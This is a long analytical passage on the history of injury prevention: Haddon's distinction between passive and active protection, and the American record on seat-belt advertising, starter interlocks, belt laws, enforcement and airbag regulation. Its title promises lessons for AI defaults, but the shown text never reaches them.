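# Passive engineered protection versus behavior-change policy in injury prevention, and what the record implies for AI defaults

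## Haddon's distinction between passive and active protection

In injury prevention, passive protection works without any action by the person it protects. Active protection works only if that person does something, usually repeatedly. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, illustrated the distinction with drinking water. Purifying a city's supply makes tap water safer for everyone who uses it, including people who have never heard of typhoid. If the city instead requires residents to boil their water, the rule protects only households that know about it, have fuel, and keep boiling.

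William Haddon was a physician at New York State's health department who in 1966 became the first head of the federal highway safety agency. He brought the two terms into use in the early 1960s to argue that proven passive measures should take priority over measures that depend on the public's continued cooperation, because the passive measures would save more people.

American road safety was mostly based on the opposite assumption. Kelley (2004), in *Lessons for addressing obesity from the history of auto hazard control*, describes decades in which officials and carmakers blamed crashes on drivers and saw better driving as the remedy. Haddon's *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, written around 1967, reports that road crashes killed more than a thousand Americans each week and injured more than four million each year.

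### Injury as a transfer of energy

Until the 1940s, scientists hardly studied injury. In *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care*, a history from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues write that many health officials saw injuries as random, unavoidable accidents.

In 1917 Hugh De Haven, a volunteer in the flying corps, was the only survivor when two training planes collided in the air. This gave him a personal reason to doubt the common view that anyone who lived through such a crash had been lucky. According to Ramsey (2015), in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*, he began to test another explanation in the 1930s, first by dropping eggs ten feet onto foam and later by collecting newspaper reports of people who had survived long falls. He worked out the forces for eight of these falls. One man he studied fell from a 175-foot smokestack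 onto loose rubble, spent a day in hospital and went back to work. Nader, in *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*, gives De Haven's estimate of the force as just under 25,000 pounds.

People survived because they stopped over a longer distance. A body that slows evenly from speed v to rest over a distance d undergoes a deceleration of v²/2d, so doubling the distance halves the force. According to De Haven, slipping on ice is worse for the head than hitting a surface at 50 miles an hour if that surface gives by five or six inches. Stopping from 50 miles an hour over six inches produces a deceleration of about 170 times gravity. A head that strikes ice at 15 miles an hour and stops within a quarter of an inch undergoes about 360 times gravity.

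In a 1942 paper, De Haven concluded that the body can briefly withstand 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across its long axis. His evidence was eight survivors of falls, found through newspapers. These cases can't show how many people survive falls, because they exclude people who died, but even one person surviving a 150-foot fall shows that such an impact is survivable. Later the Air Force physician John Paul Stapp, properly strapped into a rocket sled, decelerated from 632 miles an hour to a stop in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury. Haddon drew a broader conclusion from this work, that most people who die in car crashes would have lived in a better-designed car. The eight falls alone can't support that conclusion. It needed evidence from actual crashes, which De Haven's group at Cornell spent the following years collecting.

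In 1949 the epidemiologist John Gordon noticed that injuries, like infections, have seasons, clusters and high-risk groups. But he misidentified the agent of injury, the counterpart of the germ, as objects such as a loose board or a glass-paneled door. As Haddon explains in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), an agent is something without which the particular damage cannot occur, and people break their legs without any loose boards. The psychologist James Gibson identified the agent in 1961 when he argued that a living body can be injured only through an exchange of energy, which may be mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon reached much the same view independently three months later. He added cases in which something interferes with the body's normal energy exchange, as water does in drowning, and those in which necessary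 heat is missing, as in frostbite.

On this account, a moving car carries mechanical energy roughly as a mosquito carries the malaria parasite. One can stop the carrier, block the transfer or make the person more resistant, and Haddon stressed that none of these requires deciding who was at fault. Pasteurizing milk protects people even if nobody knows which germs were in it, and a guard over a machine's gears works regardless of why someone's hand was there.

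### The three phases and the Haddon matrix

Haddon divided every injury into the time before the damaging event, the event itself and its aftermath. Crossing these phases with the factors involved (the person, the vehicle or product, the surroundings) produces a table that the field calls the Haddon matrix. For a car crash it looks like this, with entries mostly from Haddon's own writings:

| | Person | Vehicle | Road and surroundings |
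|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the crash** | Sobriety, driving skill, choice of speed | Sound brakes and tires, good lights, a wide field of view | Clear sightlines and signs, separate paths for pedestrians |
| **During the crash** | Wearing the belt, strong bones | Belts on board, a steering column that gives way, doors that stay shut | Guardrails, poles that break away, wide medians |
| **After the crash** | Occupants and bystanders who know first aid | A fuel tank that does not spill | Ambulances with trained crews, hospitals equipped for severe injuries |

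Most of the effort in Haddon's day went into the top left cell, and there was good reason for this. Baker and Haddon cite studies in which between half and three quarters of the drivers who died in crashes they had apparently caused had been drinking. The two cells beside it, for the vehicle and the road, got less attention than they deserved. Haddon pointed out that death rates fall when states introduce vehicle inspection, and inferred that bad brakes and tires start more crashes than accident reports suggest. This is fairly weak evidence, since a state that begins inspecting cars may be changing other things too. A driver who fails to see a car coming from behind a building at an intersection will probably get the blame, although a clear view of the corner would have prevented the collision.

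De Haven's work led to the middle row. Haddon complained that for seventy years carmakers had built the steering shaft like a spear pointing at the driver's chest. They argued that cars are not supposed to crash. Haddon replied that crashes were part of the ordinary use of cars, since at least one car in five would eventually be in a crash that injured an occupant, and about one in thirty would hit a pedestrian hard enough to injure or kill. Road designers could likewise calculate how often a given pole or bridge pillar would be hit, and then remove it, shield it or make it break on impact.

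In the bottom row, the fuel tank was an engineering problem, and provision for the rest was poor. Haddon cited a survey of 133 American cities and towns in which 76 percent of respondents knew of no specific training in getting injured people out of wrecks. According to a 1966 national report, millions of people had never learned basic first aid.

The seat belt appears in two cells of the middle row. *A life course approach to injury prevention* likewise treats the presence of a belt as a feature of the vehicle and its use as a person's behavior, and says that neither is effective without the other.

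Haddon meant the matrix for planning. For each cell, a planner can ask how much money is spent there now, what is known about the results, and what another measure would cost. Haddon warned that the analysis helps people find and compare ways to carry out a policy, but does not choose the policy or provide a formula for particular cases. His followers have not always repeated this warning.

### Ten strategies in four groups

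Haddon came to prefer a different tool, a list of strategies that he published in 1970 as "On the Escape of Tigers" and later revised. It sets out ten ways to keep a hazard from doing damage. By 1980 he thought these covered every environmental hazard, including regimes that wage war. The strategies are easily grouped by where they act.

| Where it acts | Strategies | Haddon's examples |
|---|---|---|
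| **On the hazard** | Prevent its creation; reduce its amount; prevent its release; change the rate or spread of the release; change its basic qualities | Making no plutonium; less lead in paint; pasteurized milk; shutoff valves; crib slats too close together to strangle a child |
| **Between the hazard and the person** | Separate them in space or time; put a barrier between them | Walkways over a hazard; childproof closures on poisons |
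| **On the person** | Raise resistance to damage | Immunization |
| **After the damage starts** | Begin to counter it; repair and rehabilitate | Freeing trapped miners; physical rehabilitation |

To protect a toddler from drowning in a backyard pool, parents can do without a pool, have a shallow one, fence it, teach the child to swim, or learn resuscitation. Going through the list keeps people from stopping at the first idea that occurs to them, which is usually to watch the child more carefully. The National Academies' *Prevention of Injury*, a chapter of the 1985 report *Injury in America*, concluded that childproof fences had already been shown to help prevent pool drownings.

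Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, observe that most of the ten strategies point to changes in the surroundings, which protect people passively. That seems generally right, but the same strategy can either protect people passively or require them to act. A concrete median and a surgeon's glove are both barriers, but someone has to put on the glove. "Reduce the speed of vehicles" can mean limiting how fast the engine can drive the car or posting a sign that drivers must obey.

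### The active-passive scale

Haddon defined active and passive protection as two ends of a scale. Fully active measures require much action by individuals, fully passive ones require none, and many measures fall in between. Vaccination, for example, takes an appointment or two but no change of habits afterwards. The National Academies' chapter illustrates the scale with three ways to prevent child poisoning. A container that holds too little of a drug to kill a child requires no action by the parent. A childproof closure protects only if somebody puts it back on. Advice to lock the cabinet is the least effective of the three, because the parent must follow it after every use.

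"No action" refers only to the person protected; engineers still have to run the waterworks. Haddon valued the distinction partly because it forces people to ask who should do what, which also made it political. When regulators wanted to require automatic crash protection in cars, such as the airbag, Haddon's favorite example, manufacturers replied that safety was the motorist's responsibility.

The central claim comes from a 1962 paper by Haddon and James Goddard. They wrote that, in the experience of public health agencies, measures that do not need the public's continued, active cooperation are "much more efficacious than those which do." This is thin evidence because it appeals to experience, presumably with famous successes such as clean water, safe milk and vaccines, rather than comparing two measures against the same hazard. Haddon and Goddard also gave priority only to *proven* passive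 measures, a qualification that is easy to miss.

There are better reasons to believe the claim than the one they gave. According to the National Academies' chapter, a basic finding of research on health behavior is that fewer people adopt a precaution when it takes more effort or has to be repeated more often. The people at highest risk are also the hardest to influence. Teenagers wear seat belts less than adults do, whether or not a law requires it. Elderly pedestrians kept jaywalking after the police admonished them. An intensive effort at a clinic for mothers of healthy babies did not change how often the mothers left knives and matches within a child's reach. Active measures therefore tend to fail with the people they could help most, while built-in measures also reach people who are careless.

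Baker and Haddon added that the most important cause of a harm need not be the best place to intervene. A well-designed guardrail works equally well whether the crash began with a drunk driver, a blowout or an icy road.

Haddon still saw a place for measures aimed at individuals. He said they should be judged like any other measure, by how far they reduce the total damage. Later evidence supports testing such measures rather than treating Haddon's rule as absolute and dismissing them. The National Academies' *Prevention Research*, a chapter of a 1999 report, cites a randomized trial in which home visits by nurses to low-income mothers significantly reduced injuries to their children. It also cites a case-control study in which bicycle helmets, which riders have to put on for every trip, cut the risk of head injury by 85 percent.

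Car engineers use "active" and "passive" differently from Haddon. To them, "active safety" means avoiding a crash and "passive safety" means protecting people when one happens. Engineers therefore class automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect an obstacle and the driver has not reacted, as active safety, while in Haddon's terms it is passive protection. They class the ordinary seat belt as passive safety, but Haddon would call it active because somebody has to buckle it.

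### Persuasion, law and design

Safety officials have grouped their methods into education, enforcement and engineering since 1923, when, according to Sleet and colleagues, Julian Harvey introduced the "three Es." The National Academies' 1985 chapter ranked three similar strategies available to governments: persuading people to protect themselves, requiring them to do so by law, and providing automatic protection through products and surroundings. It concluded from research that legal requirements generally work better than persuasion and that automatic protection works best.

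Persuasion and legal duties on individuals are both behavior-change policy, since both rely on the person at risk to act. *Pedestrian Injury and Human Behaviour* classes education and enforcement together as active countermeasures, and engineering as passive. But laws also require much passive protection. A steering-column standard, for example, applies to a handful of manufacturers, who have engineers and can be inspected, whereas a belt law applies to every driver on every trip.

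The ranking holds on average, but the gaps between the ranks vary widely. About half of American motorcyclists wore helmets where no law required them, compared with nearly all where a law did. Violations of helmet laws are easy to spot, and with nearly everyone complying, a passive device could add little. Speed limits work less well because many motorists break them even under intensive enforcement. Still, according to the 1999 chapter, the national limit of 55 miles an hour, which Congress had imposed to save fuel, saved hundreds to thousands of lives a year.

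On design, Sleet and colleagues cite an estimate that federal vehicle standards saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. Some of those lives should be credited to active protection, because the standards include the requirement that cars have seat belts, which work only when people fasten them.

Driver education was the main test of persuasion, and it was the accepted approach when Haddon began to write. After the Second World War, high schools across the United States started driving courses. Car companies supplied free cars, and both they and insurers supported the coursework. From the early 1950s, officials regarded the courses as essential to road safety. Daniel Patrick Moynihan questioned this in a 1968 federal report, but systematic evaluation began only in 1975. According to Kelley, studies over the next decade or so found that the courses did not reduce crashes among their graduates.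 The courses even seemed to do harm, because they led teenagers to start driving earlier.

The harm is the more instructive result because a course could make every student a slightly better driver and still add to deaths if it also led the age group that crashes most to get licenses earlier. Kelley advocates vehicle regulation and summarizes a whole series of studies in one sentence, so the claim warrants some caution. However, the National Academies' 1985 chapter similarly concluded that no scientific evaluation had justified the faith and large budgets given to driver education. The problem was not teaching itself, since the same chapter credits a school program with reducing pedestrian injuries to children.

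### Effectiveness and coverage

A simple product makes it possible to compare measures as different as a belt law and a guardrail:

**share of deaths prevented = effectiveness × coverage**

Effectiveness is the share of deaths that a measure prevents among people who have its protection when the event happens. Coverage is the share of people at risk who have that protection at the time. If 1,000 people a year would die in a certain kind of crash without protection, a device that prevents half of the deaths among its users, and that one person in five uses, saves 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100 of them. A less effective device that prevents only a fifth of the deaths, but is built into every car, saves 200. The first device would save as many only if its use doubled to two people in five.

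This example illustrates Haddon's case for passive protection, which depends on how effective each measure is and how many people it covers. A highly effective active measure, backed by a well-enforced law, can prevent more injuries than a mediocre passive one. Passive measures also take time to reach full coverage, because new equipment spreads only as fast as people replace their cars. Baker and Haddon warned that many years would pass before most cars had it. In the meantime, a policy that gets people to use the equipment they already own may prevent more injuries.

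The calculation also treats the 1,000 as fixed. If people take more risks because they feel better protected, which researchers call risk compensation, there will be more crashes and part of the gain will be lost.

Coverage is hard to measure because people who skip a precaution are often more likely to crash. If 70 percent of drivers wear belts and the other 30 percent have serious crashes at twice the rate, 70 of every 130 such crashes will involve a belted driver, so coverage in serious crashes is 54 percent. If belts prevent half of the deaths, they will reduce deaths by 27 percent, whereas a roadside count would predict 35 percent. The National Academies' 1985 chapter describes this pattern in countries with belt laws. Teenagers and people with high blood alcohol buckled up much less than others, and deaths typically fell by less than researchers had expected from the known effectiveness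 of belts.

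## Seat belts: advertising, starter locks and laws

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) reports that wearing a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death in the front seat of a car by 45 percent. For decades belts did little good because few Americans wore them.

In the early 1960s, buyers had to order seat belts as an option. Only 9 percent of American cars had them in 1963, according to *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*, but about 47 percent of those owners always wore them on local trips and 74 percent always did on longer ones. From 1968, federal rules required belts in every new car, so most people who had belts had never asked for them. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Haddon ran after leaving government, observed more than 4,000 drivers of cars built between 1968 and 1971.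 *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) reports that 16 percent wore lap belts in large metropolitan areas and 9 percent did in small cities.

### Advertising

Safety groups first tried to persuade people to wear seat belts. In 1968 the National Safety Council ran a large national campaign, "Buckle Up for Safety," but nobody documented its effect on belt use. A local campaign in Oakland County, Michigan, raised belt use among drivers from 18 to 21 percent but had no effect on use among passengers, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*.

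Haddon's institute ran a much better test. Robertson, Kelley and colleagues (1974), in *A controlled study of the effect of television messages*, used a medium-size city with two separate television cables, an arrangement designed for market research. About half of the 13,000 subscribers were on each cable. The researchers first surveyed people they had seen driving with and without belts, to learn what distinguished the two groups. Then they showed professionally made messages about belts on one cable only, in prime time and as often as a major advertiser would. Baker and Haddon estimated that a national campaign of this kind would cost about seven million dollars. The researchers found no significant difference in observed belt use between drivers from the two sets of households.

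This result suited Haddon, a co-author, but the design left fairly little room for bias. Both groups lived in the same city, with the same roads, police and news, and the researchers watched what drivers did instead of asking them. Still, the study tested only one set of messages in one city, and a null result can't rule out a small gain.

Other American campaigns of the period suggest that advertising could achieve little more than a small gain. *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety* (Fleischer, 1972) concluded from 22,000 observations of vehicles and 2,000 telephone interviews that a 1971 broadcast campaign had little effect on either belt use or attitudes. Later in the decade, a car industry group spent nearly a million dollars on advertising in southeast Michigan and raised belt use by four or five percentage points. Sweden did better, reaching 36 percent in 1974,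 but only after three years of publicity combined with incentives. According to the Transportation Research Board, this is the highest rate any such campaign is known to have reached.

Most motorists already knew that belts reduce injuries, as the psychologist Lichtenstein noted, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. People who didn't wear belts gave the low risk as one of their reasons, and the risk on any single trip is indeed low. The journalist Gladwell, in *Wrong Turn*, puts the average driver's crash rate at one every 61,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drives ten miles at a time without a belt will make about 6,000 trips, on average, before the first crash, and each uneventful trip makes the belt seem less necessary.

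Persuasion may work better when it is personal. In *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 218 young adults who did not always buckle up to a six-week text message program or a control group. At six weeks, 41 percent of the program group said they always wore a belt, compared with 20 percent of the control group. These results are self-reported and cover a short period. Nearly every state also required belts by 2022, so the trial is weak evidence of what text messages would have done in 1972.

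### The buzzer and the starter interlock

Starting January 1, 1972, regulators required new cars without automatic protection to sound a buzzer for a minute and flash a message if people in front had not fastened their belts. Haddon's institute observed 5,600 cars of that model year, about half of which had the new system. Drivers wore belts in 18 percent of the cars with the buzzer and 16 percent of those without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. According to Baker and Haddon, most people found ways around the system.

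In most new cars of the 1974 model year, a starter interlock prevented the engine from starting until the driver and any passenger in the other front window seat had fastened their belts. Regulators wanted to require automatic protection, and the interlock gave carmakers an alternative. Representative John Moss later told the House that the idea came from White House intervention after President Nixon met Henry Ford II in 1971. Even so, General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat asked the agency to drop the interlock because they feared that unreliable ones would anger customers. The agency dismissed this worry as speculative.

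The interlock roughly doubled belt use. The institute's observers found that 44 percent of city drivers in cars with interlocks wore both lap and shoulder belts and another 9 percent wore only the lap belt. In cars with the older buzzer, the figures were 8 and 19 percent. Baker and Haddon summarized this comparison by saying that about half of drivers buckled up with the interlock and a quarter without it. The carmakers' surveys gave somewhat higher rates. General Motors observed 55 percent of drivers around Detroit using the shoulder belt, and Ford counted 63 percent wearing both belts, though Ford's sample was people it had invited to discuss their new cars.

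University of Michigan researchers studied cars towed away after crashes. People in 1974 models were ten times as likely to be wearing the full lap and shoulder belt as people in 1973 models. This is stronger evidence than a roadside count because it measures belt use among people who crashed. But the belts also changed between the two model years, so the interlock probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

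Nearly half of the drivers in the institute's sample still wore no belt. Many owners permanently disabled the interlock, often with the help of mechanics. By March 1974 the agency expected belt use in these cars to fall as more people learned to disconnect the device.

Congress acted before that could happen. Within weeks of the first 1974 models going on sale, the agency had received more than 400 letters about the interlock, and it estimated that over 98 percent opposed it. Newspapers reported malfunctions, and House members talked about stranded motorists and individual liberty. In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to forbid the requirement, and the Senate voted 64 to 21 against it a month later. The law President Ford signed on October 28 ended the requirements for the interlock and a continuous buzzer. It also gave Congress a chance to block any future rule that required restraints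 other than belts. Later that year Congress withdrew the grants it had created in 1973 for states that passed belt laws.

James Gregory, who ran the agency at the time, later said that the interlock had saved lives. He was probably right, since it increased belt use, but it lasted little more than one model year. The interlock was not passive protection in Haddon's sense, because drivers still had to buckle up on every trip. If the device failed, it could strand even drivers who had buckled up.

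### Belt laws abroad

In December 1970 the Australian state of Victoria passed the first law requiring people in cars to wear belts, with a fine of 20 Australian dollars. Publicity campaigns in Australia had brought belt use to only about 22 percent. With the law in force, observers in Victoria found 75 percent of people belted in metropolitan areas and 64 percent in the countryside. By January 1972 every Australian state had a similar requirement.

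Over the law's first nine months, deaths of car occupants were also lower than in the same months a year earlier, by 24 percent in metropolitan Victoria and 13 percent in rural areas. If a belt prevents 45 percent of deaths, raising use from 20 to 75 percent should reduce deaths by about 27 percent. The metropolitan result is close to this, but the rural one is well below it. A change in traffic or an unusually bad previous year could also explain a drop from one year to the next. New South Wales provides a better check, because researchers there compared deaths with a ten-year trend and found them about 25 percent lower than expected. Researchers later disputed whether belted drivers take more risks, but any such effect was evidently too small to cancel the reduction in deaths.

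Seven European countries had passed belt laws by 1977, and belt use rose greatly in all of them. The Transportation Research Board gives a median increase of about 45 percent.

### Why American experts expected laws to fail

At least twelve American state legislatures considered belt laws in 1972, but none passed one. Puerto Rico passed a belt law in 1973, but no state did until 1984. During those years, some of the people who had done most for car safety gave belt laws little support.

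Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* helped bring about federal regulation of cars, thought a mandate might provoke what he later called a "mindless reaction." He told Gladwell that Americans have a libertarian streak that Europeans lack. He also saw practical difficulties, such as how many tickets the police would have to write, what to do about back seats and small children, and what would happen when drivers crossed state lines. Joan Claybrook, a former assistant to Haddon who became head of the federal agency in 1977, often said that it is easier to get twenty car companies to do something than 200 million Americans. In 1984 she wrote that there was "massive public resistance to adult safety belt usage" and that laws were unlikely to pass or win wide acceptance.

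Airbag supporters also had a strategic reason to distrust belt laws, because carmakers promoted them as an alternative to airbags. Richard Peet, a congressional aide who had helped draft the 1973 grants, started an organization to promote belts. He recalled that people who worked for Nader's organization accused him of selling out the airbag movement. Claybrook says that she did write to every governor in favor of belt laws and that none would help. Gladwell is arguing against Haddon's followers and probably gives them too little credit, but Nader admitted that belt use had risen far higher than he expected. He had thought it would be hard to reach even 50 percent.

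Their pessimism was understandable after advertising and the buzzer had failed and Congress had just rejected the interlock, but none of this was evidence about laws. That evidence came from abroad, and it was strong. Americans might have responded differently, but the way to find out was to try a law in one state and count how many people wore belts.

The delay led to avoidable deaths. Bigelow (1979), a member of the agency's staff, estimated in *Review of Programs Designed to Encourage Use of Safety Belts* that raising belt use from 14 to 70 percent would save more than 9,000 lives a year. The first American laws would not have saved that many, because they were weaker than Australia's.

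### New York's law and its spread

In 1984 a coalition of medical groups persuaded New York to pass the first state belt law. The car industry played a larger part in most of the later laws. Carmakers would avoid a requirement for automatic restraints if belt laws meeting certain minimum terms covered two-thirds of the population, so they funded Traffic Safety Now, which lobbied in state after state. By 1987 more than thirty states had belt laws. Claybrook had been right that a few companies are easier to influence than the whole public, but here the companies' lobbying also helped change the public's behavior.

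In states that passed laws in these years, seat belt use rose by more than 30 percentage points on average, though it often fell somewhat within a year. The national rate rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 42 percent in 1987. In the three years before New York's law, the agency had enlisted scores of medical, educational and civic groups to encourage voluntary use, and the rate had risen from about 11 percent to 14 percent. The Transportation Research Board reports a common belief that this work made the laws easier to pass, which is plausible but hard to check.

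### Primary and secondary enforcement

As a compromise, most states chose secondary enforcement, which lets police ticket someone for being unbelted only if they had another reason to stop the car, such as an expired license tag. Under primary enforcement, police may stop a car and write a ticket because someone inside is unbelted. By the end of the 1980s, American belt use was stuck at about 50 percent, while some Canadian provinces, where police enforced belt laws in highly visible campaigns, were approaching 90 percent.

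Elmira, New York, tried the Canadian approach in the mid-1980s, and its intensive, well-publicized police campaign raised belt use from 49 to 77 percent. The federal agency then supported similar programs in 12 to 20 states during the 1990s. These programs averaged five waves of enforcement and raised belt use by 16 or 17 percentage points in states with primary laws, but only five or six in states with secondary laws. This suggests that much of the effect came from officers' power to stop drivers for a belt violation alone, although states with primary laws may also have differed in other ways, such as how willing their police were to enforce them.

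Several states later switched from secondary to primary enforcement, and belt use rose fairly quickly, by more than ten percentage points on average. An increase from 60 to 70 percent would reduce deaths by about 6 percent if the new wearers crashed as often as everyone else, and by more if they crashed more often, as people who don't wear belts tend to.

Advertising proved useful once there was enforcement to publicize. The national Click It or Ticket campaign begins with free publicity, moves on to paid advertising and ends with two weeks of visible enforcement. According to *Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes in Upstate and Long Island New York*, earlier evaluations found that belt use rose in at least 43 of 50 participating states and territories. Much of the message had changed since the television spots of the 1970s, which warned people about a crash that would probably never happen to them.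 The new advertisements warned that they might get a ticket that week.

### From a rule to a habit

National seat belt use reached 71 percent in 2000 and 91.3 percent in the June 2025 federal survey, which covers adults in front seats during daylight. Use remains lower among people in pickup trucks, at 85.6 percent, and in back seats, according to NHTSA's *Occupant Restraint Use in 2025* (2026).

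The type of seat belt law now makes much less difference than it once did. In 2025, belt use was 91.9 percent in the District of Columbia and the 35 states with primary laws, and 88.7 percent in the remaining states. The margins of error overlap. In most of the remaining states, an officer can act against an unbelted driver only if the driver commits some other offense, and in New Hampshire adults may legally ride without a belt.

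Fear of a ticket can't easily explain that. B. J. Campbell, a veteran belt researcher, told Gladwell that wearing a belt is a habit, which people either have or lack. Bigelow had assumed the same in 1979 and concluded that the habit should start early. All states passed child-seat laws between 1977 and 1985, and the share of young children riding in safety seats rose from under 15 percent to over half. Many of today's drivers therefore grew up strapped in. More comfortable belts probably helped too, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the laws.

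A seat belt is still active protection, but habit removes most of the effort of fastening it. The law's main contribution may have been to get people to buckle up often enough, whatever their reason, that they stopped thinking about it. In the United States, this took much longer than Haddon's critics sometimes imply. Victoria reached 75 percent belt use within about a year, but the United States took sixteen years from New York's law to pass 70 percent, about as long as it takes to replace most of the cars on the road.

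### The people who still don't buckle up

In 2024, about 9 percent of front-seat occupants on the road by day still did not wear seat belts, but unbelted people made up 39.7 percent of the front-seat occupants who died in daytime crashes. Being unbelted makes a crash deadlier, but that explains only part of the gap. If unbelted people had the same crashes as everyone else, they would make up about 15 percent of the dead. To make up 40 percent, they must be in potentially fatal crashes at nearly four times the rate of people who wear belts.

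Roughly 73 percent of people in potentially fatal crashes wear seat belts, compared with 91 percent in the roadside count. Belts therefore prevent about a third of the deaths that would otherwise occur, rather than the 41 percent that the roadside count implies. According to the National Safety Council, 60 percent of the vehicle occupants aged 21 to 34 who die are unrestrained, compared with 26 percent of those aged 75 and over. The unrestrained share is also higher among men and at night, when federal observers do not count belt use.

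Bigelow described a group of confirmed non-users who seemed determined to defeat any system. Some of today's unbelted drivers are presumably like them. Others buckle up on the highway but forget on the way to the store, and a reminder might work on them.

### Belt reminders

Until recently the federal standard required a belt warning only for the driver's seat. In 2012 Congress told the agency to begin work on a rule for rear seats, and the agency issued one in January 2025. The rule requires a warning for the rear seats and extends a stronger version of the driver's warning to the front passenger. The first warning sound for an unbelted person in front must last at least 30 seconds, unless the person buckles up or leaves the seat or the second phase of the warning begins.

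The expected benefit is modest. NHTSA estimates that the rule will save about 50 lives and prevent more than 500 injuries a year once it is fully in effect. The agency estimates that belts saved 14,955 lives in 2017.

Carmakers originally had until September 1, 2026, to install the front-seat warnings and until September 1, 2027, to install the rear ones. They objected that testing new software on a single model usually takes them 24 to 36 months, and the rule gave them 15 months for all their models. In April 2026 NHTSA largely accepted this argument. Its interim rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026), moved both deadlines to September 1, 2028, with an extra year for companies that finish or alter vehicles built by others. When NHTSA first proposed requiring the warnings, safety groups asked for a shorter deadline for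 rear seats, arguing that delay would lead to more deaths. The agency said it could not quantify the effect of the postponement. It planned to issue a final rule after considering public comments, due by May 21.

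## Airbags: what was promised and what they did

An airbag protects people who never formed the habit of buckling up, so William Haddon preferred it to the seat belt. In 1968 engineers from a Cleveland parts maker brought him a prototype, a nylon cushion they called the People Saver. His assistant Joan Claybrook told Gladwell that he was ecstatic. John Hetrick had already applied for a patent on the idea in 1952, after he ran his car into a ditch and remembered how a torpedo's compressed air had once suddenly shot its canvas cover upward.

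Haddon's followers called the airbag a "technological vaccine" and expected it to replace the seat belt. Instead, it supplemented the belt, mainly because of how people move in a crash.

### How an airbag works

When a car crashes, the people inside keep moving until something stops them. Without protection, they are stopped by the steering wheel, dashboard or windshield. Belts and airbags apply De Haven's principle of stopping people over a longer distance.

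Sensors measure how sharply the car is slowing and trigger the airbag to fill with gas if the crash is severe enough. According to Mueller's *Airbags*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the bag typically inflates for someone not wearing a seat belt in a crash equivalent to hitting a rigid wall at 10 to 12 miles an hour. For someone wearing a belt, the usual threshold is about 16 miles an hour, because the belt alone is likely to be enough at lower speeds.

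Gladwell describes a 1994 crash in New Jersey in which Stephen Capoferri's minivan struck the side of a Jeep and changed speed by about 25 miles an hour. Within 30 milliseconds, Capoferri's body had taken up the slack in his belt. The belt stretched by as much as six inches and pressed his chest in by two inches. The airbag came toward him at more than 100 miles an hour, covered his face and upper chest after 40 to 50 milliseconds, and deflated. After 100 milliseconds he was back against his seat, and he walked away.

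*Airbag benefits, airbag costs* (2004), by Leonard Evans, reports that an airbag's surface can reach 150 miles an hour. If a car loses 25 miles an hour evenly over a tenth of a second, an unbelted driver moves about five and a half inches toward the wheel in the first half of that time and more than sixteen inches in the second half, so the bag has to inflate fast enough to be full by about the midpoint. Evans, a physicist who worked for many years at General Motors, which fought the airbag requirement, is the airbag's most persistent critic.

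A front airbag cushions only what moves straight into it. Capoferri hit the Jeep at a slight angle, so without a belt he would have slid past the bag toward the mirror or the windshield pillar. The Jeep's driver, Robert Day, was not wearing a belt and died when the door struck him from the side. A front airbag could not have helped him. In some crashes the bag does not inflate. Evans counted 4,770 drivers in seats with airbags who died in head-on impacts in 2002, and at least 719 of their airbags did not inflate.

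### From the 1969 proposal to the 1991 law

In July 1969, federal regulators first proposed requiring inflatable restraints. The rule they adopted the next year required "passive restraints" of any kind, so carmakers could also use automatic belts, which wrap around people as they close the door. A federal appeals court sent the rule back in 1972 because the agency had not specified its test dummy precisely enough. Carmakers could then use the starter interlock instead for two years, and further postponements followed. In 1977 President Carter's transportation secretary, Brock Adams, ordered passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984.

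The Reagan administration revoked this order in October 1981. Carmakers had planned to meet it almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could detach, and the agency said it could no longer be sure that such belts would raise belt use. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled the revocation arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. The Court required the agency to give reasons for whatever it did next, but did not order airbags.

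The next transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, restored the requirement in 1984. It would start with some 1987 models unless enough states passed belt laws. Too few of the laws met her terms, so the requirement took effect. Buyers' preferences then decided the choice between airbags and automatic belts. According to Albaum, customers believed airbags were safer, and by the early 1990s carmakers that had opposed the rule found that driver airbags helped sell cars. More than half of new cars had at least one airbag by 1992. A 1991 law required airbags for both front seats in all new cars from the 1998 model year, almost thirty years after the first proposal, and in light trucks a year later.

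### Forecasts and results

In the early 1970s the agency estimated that airbags could save about 28,000 people a year. Don Huelke, a University of Michigan researcher on one of its advisory committees, recalled that someone then pointed out that frontal crashes killed fewer drivers than that. The estimate supporting the 1977 order was lower. According to Evans's *The dramatic failure of US safety policy* (2004), the agency expected airbags to cut unbelted people's risk of death by about 40 percent and save 12,100 lives a year.

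Even a 40 percent reduction in deaths was implausible, because only about half of deaths occur in frontal crashes and the bag would have had to prevent roughly 80 percent of those. Better evidence had existed since 1973, when four General Motors engineers reviewed the records of 706 people who died in crashes and judged that airbags would have saved 18 percent of those in front seats. The agency discounted the company's evidence because General Motors was an interested party. The suspicion was reasonable, but the method probably favored airbags. The engineers looked only at people who had died, so they could count the people an airbag would have saved but not those it would have killed.

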